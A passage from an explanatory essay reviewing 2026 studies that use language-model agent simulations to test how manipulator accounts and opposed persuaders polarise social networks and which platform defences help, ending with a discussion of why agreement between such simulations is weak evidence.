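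In the June 2026 study mentioned at the start, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues used language models to simulate a deliberate attempt to divide people. GPT-4.1-mini played most of the users. At each step, one user wrote a short post, and everyone connected to that user read it and reported a new opinion. The simulations used networks from Twitter and Reddit data and one artificial network. Each result is an average over ten runs.

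The researchers turned two, four or six users into manipulators by giving them extreme opinions on the side they already favoured and making them post more often. Polarisation rose faster and further with more manipulators. Manipulators who never changed their minds had a much larger effect than those who could still be persuaded, whose influence often faded. This matches the role of a source in the 2019 model. The paper presents its results as curves without stating network sizes or numerical effects, so the increase is hard to compare with the variances in other studies.

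Some defences used moderators appointed from among the users, and the rest changed the system for everybody, for example by adding neutral posts, filtering extreme ones or creating links between strangers. Most defences reduced polarisation during an attack, but it generally stayed higher than it was without manipulators.

Moderators who argued against the dominant view around them were generally more effective than neutral ones in highly polarised conditions. Without manipulators, however, they could increase polarisation by exposing moderate users to extreme views, so a platform would need to detect an attack before using them. Encouraging everyone to post more also worked fairly well because it reduced the manipulators' share of messages, as the counting rule would predict.

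The pattern was similar with two other language models and on topics such as remote working and universal basic income, though the size and speed of the increase varied. Manipulation was more effective in networks with clearer communities. Because the manipulators followed fixed rules, the study doesn't show what learning would add.

### One persuader against two

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026) compares a single persuader with two opposed ones. The networks had 18 to 42 members and used the links between real Twitter users. Four language models each played the users in separate runs, debating 55 policy statements for ten rounds. With two random seeds for each combination, there were 4,400 runs.

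The table gives results for GPT-4o, with opinions measured from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | One persuader | Two opposed persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Users who ended opposed to the statement | 4.5% | 25.5% |
| Users who started neutral and went back and forth | about 19% | 57.8% |

With one persuader, the shift was one-sided, and 53.4% of users ended in favour after moving at least 0.10 in that direction. A second persuader won some users over to the other side and left many more wavering. Azzimonti and Fernandes's bots produced a similar pattern.

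When there was one persuader, 22% to 52% of users in the densest network, where 65% of possible links existed, moved towards it, depending on the language model, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser networks. When there were two persuaders, the pattern reversed, and a larger share of users moved towards the first persuader in the densest network than in the others. Testing only one persuader would therefore give a misleading idea of which networks are easy to influence.

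In the runs with two persuaders, about 50 direct messages from one side were associated with a total movement of 0.16 to 0.32 in its direction. Messages passed on by other users usually had a much smaller effect. The 2019 agent depends heavily on listeners forwarding its messages, so this is a reason to doubt that its advantage would carry over. The comparison isn't exact, because these persuaders posted to their followers instead of choosing a route for each message.

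Users also rarely reversed their position openly, doing so in only 0.18% of messages, although repeated measurements showed many of them shifting their views. A platform that looked only for open reversals would miss nearly all of these shifts.

With two persuaders, the average opinion on each topic ended close to the view the language model expresses when it has no assigned character and has seen no posts. The simulated users' starting opinions came from their positions in the network, so they weren't simply returning to where they began. The language model's default views seem to have shaped the result. In a simulation of real voters, that would be an error, and researchers could mistake it for public resistance to manipulation.

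### Why agreement between simulations is weak evidence

In both the numerical models and the language-model simulations, a lone persuader tends to shift a population, opposed persuaders tend to divide it, and a few stubborn accounts can have a large effect. The two methods are far from independent, so this agreement does little to confirm the numerical models.

Researchers often build the same assumptions into language-model simulations as into older opinion models. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues gave each simulated user a stubbornness score and told the language model that higher scores limit how far an opinion moves. The language model wrote the posts and chose the new opinion, but its instructions already contained part of the update rule. The simulation also took its manipulators, fixed network and use of variance from the older models.

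*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated influence campaigns among up to 100,000 agents. A fixed rule, set before each run, determined how much each message changed an agent's beliefs. The researchers state that the resulting measure "does not estimate real-world persuasion". Adding agents makes the average more precise but can't correct an error in the rule.

When Bouleimen and colleagues repeated the same run with a language model, they got practically identical ratings, even at settings meant to produce variety. A thousand users simulated by one model may therefore share its habits and mistakes, whereas the errors of a thousand real people partly cancel out. Language models have also learned from much writing about political division, so they may reproduce what people say about polarised societies.

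Researchers comparing simulations are in the same position as Maya when three friends praise the tram. Suppose a simulation is twice as likely to show polarisation when real people would polarise as when they wouldn't. If two independent simulations both showed it, the odds that real people would polarise should quadruple. But if both got the result from the same assumption about stubborn users, the second would add almost nothing, so the odds should only about double.

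A better test would show the same messages to people and to simulated users. Researchers could recruit a few hundred volunteers, place them in small online networks, and give them harmless arguments about an unfamiliar local issue. Before the experiment, they would record what the counting rule, an averaging rule and several language models predict for the mean and the variance. They could then see which prediction came closest, and whether it still held a month later.
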